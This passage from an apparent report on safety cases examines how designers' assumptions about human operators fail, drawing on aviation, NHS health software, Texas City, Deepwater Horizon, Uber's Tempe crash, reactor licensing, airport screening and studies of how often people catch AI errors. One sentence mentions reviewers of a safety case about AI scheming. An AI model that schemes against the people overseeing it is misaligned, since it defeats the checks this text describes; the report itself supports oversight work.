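Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes how the act changed the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers' employees and ordered the agency to review its cockpit design requirements. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that, like MCAS, can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

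*FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021) lists another provision, which forbids the FAA to certify a new or amended design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The ban starts the day after the FAA issues the required regulations. A further provision requires manufacturers to give the FAA the information needed to train crews on cockpit systems. Congress did not specify how many seconds would count as realistic, and in early 2021 the FAA was only beginning to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

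Abbott also summarises the advice of a special committee that the Department of Transportation set up after the crashes. The committee wanted tests to include several failures at once and to use trained pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft. It also recommended that manufacturers give airlines a summary of the assumptions behind the safety assessment. Airlines would then have to watch for early signs that an assumption was wrong. This is close to the railways' application conditions, but usefully adds that the operator keeps checking after the system enters service.

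The FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on system safety assessments in August 2024, but guidance on alerts has taken longer. According to FAA (2024), an advisory subcommittee repeated its request that research on advanced cockpit alerts begin as soon as possible. The subcommittee expected the research to take several years and said updated guidance was urgently needed because new aircraft were on the way.

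Manufacturers have meanwhile developed their own methods. GAMA (2023), a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes, including those on pilots' response times and on choosing representative pilots. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a 2024 method for predicting crew errors and judging their severity. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) explains how to choose pilots for tests, which matters because a manufacturer's own test pilots may know the system much better than an airline crew does. A manufacturer that follows these industry documents still has to satisfy the FAA.

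### Two safety cases for one piece of health software

England's National Health Service (NHS) has one standard, DCB0129, for the manufacturer of a health IT system and another, DCB0160, for the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital trust or a family doctor's surgery. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The manufacturer assesses the product for its intended use, and the deployer then assesses it again for use with its own staff, computers and ways of working.

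The hazard log links the manufacturer's safety work to the deployer's. For each hazard, it records the possible causes, the harm to patients, the measures that reduce the risk and the risk that remains. Some of those measures fall to the deployer, such as training staff or changing how staff work. The manufacturer must make these clear, and the deployer must then show how it will carry them out or find another way to control the risk.

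Take an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. One hazard is that the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. In this invented example, the two logs might contain the following:

| | Manufacturer's log | Surgery's log |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The tool mishears speech in a noisy room | Two of the consulting rooms face a main road |
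| Measure in the software | The tool marks passages it is unsure of | Staff test the marking in those two rooms |
| Human action | The doctor reads the draft before saving it | Each appointment includes two minutes for reading, and new doctors practise on drafts with planted errors |
| Evidence | Tests on recorded consultations | The clinical safety officer compares 30 notes a month with the recordings |

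The manufacturer's entry for the human action is only an assumption until somebody at the surgery fills in the right-hand column with a procedure for carrying it out. If appointments are too short for doctors to read the drafts, the surgery should discover this before it starts using the tool. The invented hospital could have used the same method to turn its 95% into a list of tasks, each assigned to a named person.

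NHS England applied both standards to such tools in its April 2025 guidance on "ambient scribing", its term for software that turns a consultation into a note or letter. It expects clinicians to review the software's output. In June 2025, it warned that non-compliant products were in wide use. No outside body has to approve the two safety cases before an organisation starts using a product. The organisation can ask for the documents when it buys a tool, but a doctor who signs up privately may bypass it, and then nobody writes the second safety case.

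The 2018 versions of both standards were still in force in 2025, while NHS England was reviewing them. AI tools make the arrangement harder to maintain because manufacturers update them often, and a surgery that designed its checks around one version's mistakes needs to know about each change.

### One owner or several

The UK's armed forces make the organisation that operates the aircraft responsible for the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that the operator understands the system and should therefore identify and manage the risks of using it. The safety case must cover procedures and people as well as equipment. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make their own safety argument.

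The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates these aircraft, considers the divided approach workable for airlines because they fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Military crews use similar aircraft for very different and often dangerous tasks. The MAX fits this explanation poorly, because the assumptions about its crews failed on ordinary passenger flights.

When the operator owns the safety case, it is less likely to go unread, because the people who rely on an assumption work for the organisation that wrote it down. Ownership helps less when the operator does not understand the design. Network Rail reviewed and accepted the Cambrian safety documents without seeing that one software failure could defeat its signallers' check. The military manual acknowledges that equipment procurement teams have often led safety cases, and that the Nimrod review criticised the lack of operator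 involvement.

| | What must be in writing | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling | Application conditions, and how each one is met | The designer, then each company that builds on the design, then the railway | An independent safety assessor and the body that accepts the system |
| US airliners | Analysis of failures, including the assumed crew response; manuals and checklists | The manufacturer; airlines train the crews | The FAA, which delegates part of the work to manufacturers' employees |
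| English health software | A hazard log and a safety case report on each side | The manufacturer and the deployer | Each organisation's own clinical safety officer |
| UK military aircraft | One safety case for equipment, procedures and people | The operating organisation | The Military Aviation Authority |

Railway rules are strictest about tracing a condition from one document to the next, while the English health standards are strictest about requiring deployers to think through their own setting. American aviation has the strongest outside regulator of the three civil systems, but before the MAX crashes the regulator's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The EU AI Act's instructions for use also rely on a designer writing to a deployer, so they could fail in the same places.

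Most of this paperwork goes from the designer to the operator, but the designer also needs reports back, because people change how they work once they trust a system. A manufacturer of note-writing software may assume in its safety case that doctors read every draft, and that may be true in the first month. If doctors are only skimming the drafts by the sixth month, the surgery will have the first chance to notice, and the safety case will be wrong until the surgery tells the manufacturer.

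## When informal practice was the safeguard: Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and Uber's test car

At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, staff drifted away from the company's own written procedure, and managers missed the change even though they had records that would have revealed it. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, the crew had almost no written procedure for a critical test. Uber gave the operators of its automated test cars clear written rules but rarely checked whether they followed them.

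### Texas City: a procedure that no longer matched the work

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated hydrocarbon liquids. They pumped liquid in for three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, its emergency relief valves opened, and flammable liquid escaped. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contract workers in or near temporary trailers and injuring 180 other people.

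The start-up procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet, which the level gauge displayed as 50%. The gauge could not measure anything above about nine feet, so operators who went higher could not easily tell how much liquid the tower held. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, used five years of computer records to find out how often operators had filled the tower past that level. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) covers 19 start-ups, including the one that ended in the explosion.

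| What the records show | Start-ups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the gauge's range | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure rose above the alarm setting | 14 |
| Both level and pressure stayed within their limits | 1 |

The operators overfilled because the level tended to swing sharply early in a start-up, and if it fell too low, it could damage the furnace. For the same reason, they often worked the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control. Veterans passed these habits on to newer staff. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. CSB concluded that the operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much.

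Like the intensive care nurses who give an urgent drug on a spoken order, the operators had adapted a rule to deal with a real difficulty, but nobody had examined whether this created another hazard. BP's policy required a hazard review before anyone changed a start-up procedure, yet managers let operators and supervisors add or remove steps without one, or mark a step "not applicable" and carry on. The tower's relief valves had probably opened during two start-ups since the beginning of 2003, and BP investigated neither. Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they did not know about the departures from procedure, although the computer records were available to managers.

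### The rule on accurate procedures

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, already had a rule against this. Paragraph (f) of its process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have clear written operating procedures, review them as often as necessary to keep them in line with current operating practice, and certify every year that they are current and accurate. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule has much the same wording.

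A company's yearly certification of its procedures does not guarantee that they are current. In a letter to an employers' group, OSHA (1994) accepted that a company may certify its procedures without reviewing them that year, as long as they were accurate to begin with and the company manages changes effectively. That is sensible where every change is reviewed, but it would not have been safe at Texas City, where staff changed steps without a review. Managers there certified the procedures annually as up to date and complete, even though the start-up procedure did not reflect several changes to the equipment.

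A company can also make a procedure accurate without making the work safer. If BP had rewritten the procedure to match what operators did, it would have been instructing them to fill the tower beyond the range of the gauge, which would have been just as dangerous. Comparing the procedure with the practice could improve safety only if someone also asked which was right. In this case the written procedure was wrong too, because it ignored the swings in level that had led operators to abandon it.

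### Would following the procedure have been enough?

After the accident, BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. This is plausible, because the procedure required the outlet valve to be on automatic control, which should have started letting liquid out of the tower long before it was full.

But the procedure did not cover much of what went wrong that day. The night shift had begun the start-up and stopped partway, and a different crew resumed it several hours later. The procedure had no instructions for stopping or resuming. It also did not require the control room operator to compare the liquid entering the tower with the liquid leaving it, or include a method for doing so. The two flows appeared on separate screens. Because of hurried spoken instructions, he believed he should not send the heavy liquid to storage.

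His instruments were also unreliable. About 16 minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid, and the reading had been falling for hours, but the true level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. The operator was also running two other units and the rest of this one, work that BP had estimated would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. The procedure included a step to ensure "adequate" staffing but didn't define the word. A trainee ticked off the step, and CSB found no sign that anyone had discussed how many people the start-up needed.

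Reliable Plant quotes Kaszniak, a CSB investigator, as saying that procedures are essential but are "the least reliable safeguard" against process accidents, and that modern control systems can shut off the flow to a tower automatically. His view is compatible with BP's argument. Operators who followed the procedure would probably have avoided the accident, but BP had given them good reason to treat it as optional, partly by describing it as a guide in its opening lines.

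In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB called on OSHA to inspect refineries and chemical plants more often, enforce its rules more strictly, and require companies to assess how mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts affect safety. The CSB made 26 recommendations in all, and urgently called on BP's board to set up an independent panel on safety oversight and culture at its North American refineries. These measures deal mainly with how companies are run, because the duty to keep procedures accurate already existed before the accident.

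### Deepwater Horizon: a test without a pass mark

In April 2010, the rig Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and was preparing to leave. Until then, the weight of heavy drilling mud had helped to hold back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, after which the cement at the bottom of the well would have to do the work. A negative pressure test checks whether the cement can, by lowering the pressure inside the well while the crew can still restore it. At Macondo, it was meant to work as follows:

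1. Pump seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the well above a depth of 8,367 feet. A thick fluid called a spacer separates the seawater from the mud.
2. Close a rubber seal around the drill pipe near the seabed, so that the mud above it no longer presses on the well below.
3. Open the top of the drill pipe until the pressure falls to zero.
4. Close the pipe and watch the gauge. If the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, the cement is holding. If it rises, oil or gas is getting in.

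On 20 April, the crew released the pressure three times, and each time it rose again, to 1,262, 773 and then 1,400 pounds per square inch. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that all parties now agree the last reading meant the cement had failed.

The two BP supervisors on the rig, the well site leaders, were concerned about the 1,400 psi pressure reading. According to BP's witnesses, a senior member of the crew from Transocean, BP's drilling contractor, attributed it to a "bladder effect". In his view, the heavy mud above the rubber seal was pressing on it and squeezing the fluid below. He said this happened all the time, and the driller apparently said he had seen it too. Every expert the commission's lawyers consulted said no such effect exists. If it did, opening the pipe would have released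 the pressure for good. Transocean disputes this account of the conversation, and the Transocean employees most involved in it died in the explosion.

One of the well site leaders discussed the reading for so long that the crew reportedly found it funny. He asked for a second test on the kill line, another pipe into the same well. The crew watched that pipe for 30 minutes and saw no pressure or flow, but the gauge on the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Since both pipes led to the same place, the readings should have matched. The kill line was probably blocked, possibly by the spacer fluid, which BP had made from leftover materials so that it could dump them at sea instead of disposing of them as hazardous waste. The group accepted the second result and went on removing mud. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

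### What the crew had in writing

Neither BP, Transocean nor the wider industry had a standard procedure for the test, and the federal regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, did not require the test. Transocean said its crews learned how to do it through general work experience. Another rig had previously tested the same well in a different way. BP's engineers wrote several plans for leaving the well, but the only detail these gave about the test was when to do it. The only instruction for the test in the final procedure from M-I SWACO, the contractor that handled the drilling mud, was to "conduct negative test".

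Written criteria already existed for other pressure tests. An older Minerals Management Service rule for testing casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, set a threshold of a 10% fall in pressure over 30 minutes. The crew had no such threshold for the negative pressure test, although it was the only test that could check the cement at the bottom of the well.

BP's engineering managers said afterwards that the crew knew how to do the test and that the short instructions should have been adequate. In the nuclear industry's terms, the managers had treated the test as skill of the craft, but that exception covers only the detail within an instruction. At Macondo, the crew had to decide which readings meant that the test had failed. BP also never stressed to the crew that the cement would be the well's only barrier while they removed the mud. The crew were in much the same position as the doctors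 in the invented hospital, who do not know how much the safety case relies on them.

### Would a written test have been enough?

BP's own investigators, as quoted by gCaptain, wrote that the guidelines gave no detailed steps, expected volumes or criteria for success, and that this placed "a higher reliance on the competency and leadership skills" of the rig's leaders. A single line such as "If the drill pipe pressure rises after you release it, stop and call the engineers on shore" could have helped. Nobody on the rig called shore for advice, and neither company required staff to report the result.

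According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, a proper procedure should specify the depth to which the crew replaces the mud, the volumes to pump, the pressures and returning fluid to expect, the criteria for passing, and how to handle odd readings. Calculating the expected volumes would have given the crew another warning, because about 15 barrels of fluid came back on the second attempt when the calculation would have predicted three to five. No one had done this calculation, but other BP well site leaders did it routinely, so at least some of the necessary knowledge existed as an informal practice elsewhere in the company.

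Even a written test procedure might not have been enough. Both well site leaders and the BP engineer who drafted plans for leaving the well said the criterion for success was whether fluid flowed. If one of them had written the procedure, he might have left out pressure, the most important evidence, and so made the misunderstanding part of the official procedure.

The crew also did not follow all their instructions. The plans had specified the kill line since 14 April, but the crew began with the drill pipe, and this departure produced the clearest warning of the day. A crew that followed the plan exactly might have seen zero pressure on a blocked kill line and looked no further. A good procedure would have covered both pipes and explained what to do if their readings disagreed, but only someone who understood the test could have written it.

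Regulators then required the test and added a safeguard in case its result was misleading. An interim rule required negative pressure tests on all wells. In the final rule of 2012, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, or BSEE, limited this to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed (a stack of heavy valves that can seal the well) and those with a mudline suspension system, which supports the casing at the seabed. Companies write their own test procedures and success criteria but must submit them for approval, so the regulator can reject a vague plan. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the test before a company removes the blowout preventer from such a well.

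BSEE's 2012 rule also requires a mechanical barrier besides cement in the final casing string. If a crew misreads the test again, the cement should no longer be the only thing holding back the oil.

### Uber's test car: clear rules and few checks

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had no formal safety plan, but the car's design shows that the company relied heavily on the operator in the driver's seat. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was supposed to have seen the danger already and taken over.

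The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, because it and Uber's own system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB later told the US Senate that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

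Uber had good written rules for its test-car operators. According to the NTSB, operators had to watch the road, take control to avoid a collision, and keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They could not use a phone, on penalty of dismissal. The operator in Tempe had completed about three weeks of training. Uber's course included practice with dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians.

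While the car was moving on public roads, she nevertheless spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because the phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

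### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and the other sat beside them, recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then combined the two jobs and gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision allowing it to run more cars. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations also covered that role.

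A driver is less likely to watch television when a colleague is in the next seat. If Uber's safety depended partly on this, the company was relying on an assumption that appeared in neither person's job description. The second person's official job was to collect data, so removing them may have seemed to make little difference to safety. Their effect on the driver is hard to measure, since they were often looking at a laptop.

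The change also weakened Uber's checks on phone use. The company said that managers randomly reviewed video from the driver-facing camera, but it could not show how often. It admitted that the reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. A colleague in the car was best placed to make such a report, but operators now worked alone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. With so few checks, this count is a poor guide to how many others broke the rule. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

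Of the three accidents, the Uber crash gives the least support to the idea that a written procedure is enough, because Uber already had one. The operator could probably have prevented the crash by following it. She had an unobstructed view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and in a police reconstruction under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a person from 637 feet away. But following the procedure meant staying alert alone, at night, on a route she had already completed 73 times in automated mode. A phone ban removes one distraction but doesn't make that task more engaging. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that Uber had a far better opportunity than the operator to prevent the collision, because it had ample time and money to design the tests against complacency.

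Arizona had also relied on the operator. An order that the governor issued 17 days before the crash required a company to send the state a written statement that it met certain requirements only if it was testing a car with nobody inside. The federal government's safety self-assessments were voluntary. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Transport Topics reported that, at a hearing in November 2019, NTSB investigators said federal and state oversight of such tests was insufficient, and the board issued six safety recommendations.

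Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and made the second formally responsible for watching the road as well as recording events. Operators now had to acknowledge the phone policy as a separate document. The company kept Volvo's automatic braking on and ended the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

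## Crediting operator skill through licences, drills and measured performance

After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted a camera that could detect when a driver looked away from the road, but not whether she would recognise a danger when she looked at it. Much of the ability to recognise danger is tacit skill, which no phone policy or checklist can supply.

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who argued that people know more than they can tell. He used the example of a cyclist, who steers towards the side on which he starts to fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. But an examiner who doesn't know the rule can still see within a minute whether somebody can ride.

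Regulators apply the same principle when a job requires more than its written procedures cover. They test workers before they start, time them in drills, or measure their performance on the job.

### What a reactor operator must pass

With few exceptions, anyone who works the controls of an American reactor needs a personal licence from the NRC. The requirements are in Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), which the NRC has amended many times. Before applying, a trainee completes the company's training, passes a medical examination and makes at least five significant changes with the controls of the plant or a matching simulator. She then takes two tests:

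- A written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the others, have seven more.
- An operating test samples 13 kinds of task, partly on a walk through the plant and partly on a simulator. The applicant has to interpret instruments, respond to alarms, control the plant in an emergency and work as one of the control room team.

The questions come partly from a systematic analysis of what operators do at that plant. The company may write both tests, but the NRC must approve them.

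The licence covers one plant and must be renewed at least every six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. She also takes an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. Operators rehearse some accidents annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a control rod that will not move.

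All this supplements written procedures, since the operating test partly checks whether the applicant follows them. It gives the NRC grounds for trusting an operator with judgements that "skill of the craft" does not cover, such as deciding what a set of readings means. A pass shows that she handled a sample of tasks well enough on one day, knowing that an examiner was watching, but it does not provide a human error probability.

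The NRC has also begun to link operators' licences to what the safety argument credits. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the NRC's new Part 53 rules create a category of "generally licensed" operators, who replace individually licensed ones at plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without crediting any human action in an accident. The NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, but operators' licences are not among the 17 main provisions listed in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

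The doctors in the invented hospital also have licences, but these show only that they can practise medicine. No examiner has tested whether they can find a wrong dose in a fluent draft written by software.

### Timing a crew

A safety case often depends on one task that a licensing examiner may never have tested. For example, a company might claim that operators will isolate a leaking pipe within 20 minutes. To test this, an instructor can start the leak on a simulator without telling the crew which fault to expect, then time them from the first alarm until they confirm that the leak has ended. If six crews take 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 16 minutes, the slowest finishes four minutes within the limit.

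For work outside the control room, the company can use a walk-through. An operator collects her tools, walks to the valve, points to it and describes each step instead of turning it, which might disturb a running plant. This measures the route and her knowledge of the equipment but not how long the valve takes to turn.

The value of a simulator trial also depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant. Part 55 requires companies to keep testing their simulators for as long as they are in use and to correct any differences they find. Salem's simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that most concerned the inspectors, so timing more crews on it would not have resolved that concern.

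Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim. If *n* independent trials all succeed, the highest plausible failure probability *p*, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. If six crews all succeed, *p* is 0.39. The table gives the number of trials needed for smaller values of *p*.

| Failure probability the company wants to claim | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
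| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

No plant has 2,995 crews, so a figure such as SPAR-H's 0.001 for a simple action cannot come from counting successful crews at one plant. The recorded times contain more information than a count of successes. In the example, the 20-minute limit is nearly four standard deviations above the average time, so an overrun would be very rare if a real emergency resembled the rehearsals, but nobody can confirm that resemblance on a simulator.

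### False threats in real baggage

Airport security screeners judge X-ray images of bags all day, so an airport can collect far more data on them than a power station can on its crews. Real bombs are too rare to provide this data, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags.

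A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Her hit rate is the share of false images she detects, and EU rules require extra training if it falls below a set threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied about 1.2 million false images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the false images was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of detecting the item in a covert test.

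But screeners detected 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on the false images. The researchers warn that a screener who detects 90% of false images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats, because real threats are harder to detect on average. A safety case that quoted the false-image figure would overstate how well screeners detect real threats.

An individual's score also depends on luck, since some images are much easier than others. Researchers express this as reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If one set of images gives a reliability of *r*, a set *k* times as large gives

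*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier part of the study, and the formula predicts that 200 would give 0.82. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining.

Over the four years, the average hit rate rose and scores clustered near the top, so screeners had to be tested on more images before their scores were reliable. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the researchers could not separate these explanations with their data. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Earlier research at an international airport found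 that about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

The data also contained only hits and misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100% while bringing the checkpoint to a halt. Some systems avoid this by showing stored images of whole bags, some of them harmless, so that the airport can count false alarms.

An average can also hide changes within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of false-image data in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined faster as the shift continued. A doctor who reads 40 drafts in a row at the end of the day may show a similar decline, so her hospital should record when she read each one.

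### Deciding what would prove the assumption wrong

A measured rate is of little use to a safety case until someone decides which result would invalidate the argument. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case found no statement of what would invalidate its argument and asked for one. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, requires companies to make such decisions through safety performance indicators. The standard was written for products that work without human intervention, so using its indicators for human supervisors goes beyond their original purpose.

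*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to repair its argument. A measure of how smoothly a car corners is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

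Indicators can be lagging, which means they count harm that has already happened, or leading, which means they give warning of it. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain, UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. The invented hospital might choose these three:

| What the safety case needs | Measurement | The hospital acts if it is | Type |
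|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch enough errors to keep harmful letters to 20 a month | Share of deliberately planted errors that doctors correct | Below 90% | Leading |
| Doctors read each draft before signing | Share of drafts signed within 20 seconds | Above 5% | Leading |
| Few harmful letters reach patients | Harmful errors that family doctors report in a month | Above 5 | Lagging |

A claim can be false even when its indicator shows no problem. A doctor who opens a draft, answers the telephone and then signs without reading will pass the 20-second test. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also acknowledge that a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor. They suggest a second level of checks on the indicators. For example, if a patient is harmed and none of the leading indicators showed a problem beforehand, the company needs different indicators.

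UL 4600 also requires companies to link each measurement to the product version it came from, and to consider whether the indicators are still suitable after a software update. Both rules would suit AI tools, since a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar thinking to people who work with AI. They expect some of the designers' assumptions to fail once a system is in use, and propose repeating the assessment throughout its life. Their method uses diagrams to examine whether a design helps people anticipate and control what the system does. It could reveal that a screen hides a patient's record, but a hospital would still need a trial to find out how many errors its doctors catch.

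### How often people catch AI errors

Recent figures vary so widely that the hospital could find one to support almost any claim. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on clinical notes, cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

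*For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, reports a far better result for speech recognition, an older technology. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in the transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. One likely reason for the difference is that a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while a language model can put a wrong dose in a sentence that looks normal.

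If these rates applied to the hospital's 200 harmful drafts a month, about 25 harmful letters would go out at the higher rate and between 133 and 150 at the lower one, compared with the ten the hospital claims. Neither study tested discharge summaries, so the hospital can't infer its own rate from them, but their results make its unmeasured 95% hard to accept.

*For the record* suggests that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot, because they have to think of something that is not on the page. AI reviewers have the same trouble. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether an AI judge would score a flawed note below its correct version. One judge did so 89% of the time when the note contained something wrong, but only about 56% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

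The judges did better when they listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Among the versions without too many false alarms, the best detected only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct notes. The experiment tested software, but doctors could try the same approach by listing a patient's allergies and medicines before they open the draft.

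Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar weakness after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some of the systems may have scored well partly by flagging a lot of possible errors. A hospital could use an AI reviewer as a second check on its letters, but should not rely on it to catch a missing allergy.

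Many researchers measure something easier than the catch rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. These studies commonly measured message length and how much clinicians edited the drafts. The amount of editing is a poor guide to safety, because a doctor may rewrite the greeting but miss a wrong dose.

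Other researchers assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags mistakes in American food assistance payments, and assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When the researchers vary this figure from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target for payment errors rises from 17 to 21 if staff review only flagged cases, and from 24 to 27 if they also carry out ordinary reviews. Even 60% is about twice what the physicians achieved, though the physicians had no flags to show them where to look.

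### Planting errors in discharge summaries

The hospital could adapt the airports' method to test its 95%:

1. Collect harmful errors that the tool has really made, and copy them in roughly the same proportions, including the omissions.
2. Plant one in 1% of drafts, or about 100 a month. Doctors know that the programme exists but not which drafts it affects.
3. When a doctor signs an altered draft, hold the letter back, tell her whether she caught the error, and show her the original draft to check again.
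4. Count a catch only if she corrected the planted error, and keep a separate count of correct passages that she changed for the worse.
5. Have other clinicians compare a random sample of signed letters with the patients' records, to look for errors that the tool made by itself.

The third step introduces a new hazard, because a software fault could send a planted wrong dose to a real patient. The hospital's safety case would have to address this. The hospital could use invented patients instead, but no doctor would know them, so the trial would miss part of the doctors' tacit skill.

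Suppose doctors catch 95 of the first 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to between 4 and 22 harmful letters a month, so the result doesn't quite show that the hospital stays within its limit of 20. If doctors have caught 380 out of 400 after four months, the interval narrows to between 92% and 97%, or roughly 7 to 15 letters. But if doctors caught only 60 of the first 100, the hospital could reject its claim after only a month.

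These intervals are slightly too narrow because they treat every check as independent, when one careless doctor may account for several misses. The hospital could not easily identify that doctor. With 50 doctors, each would see about two planted errors a month and would take more than four years to see 100, the number that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. The trial can therefore support a claim about the hospital as a whole but provides little evidence about any individual doctor.

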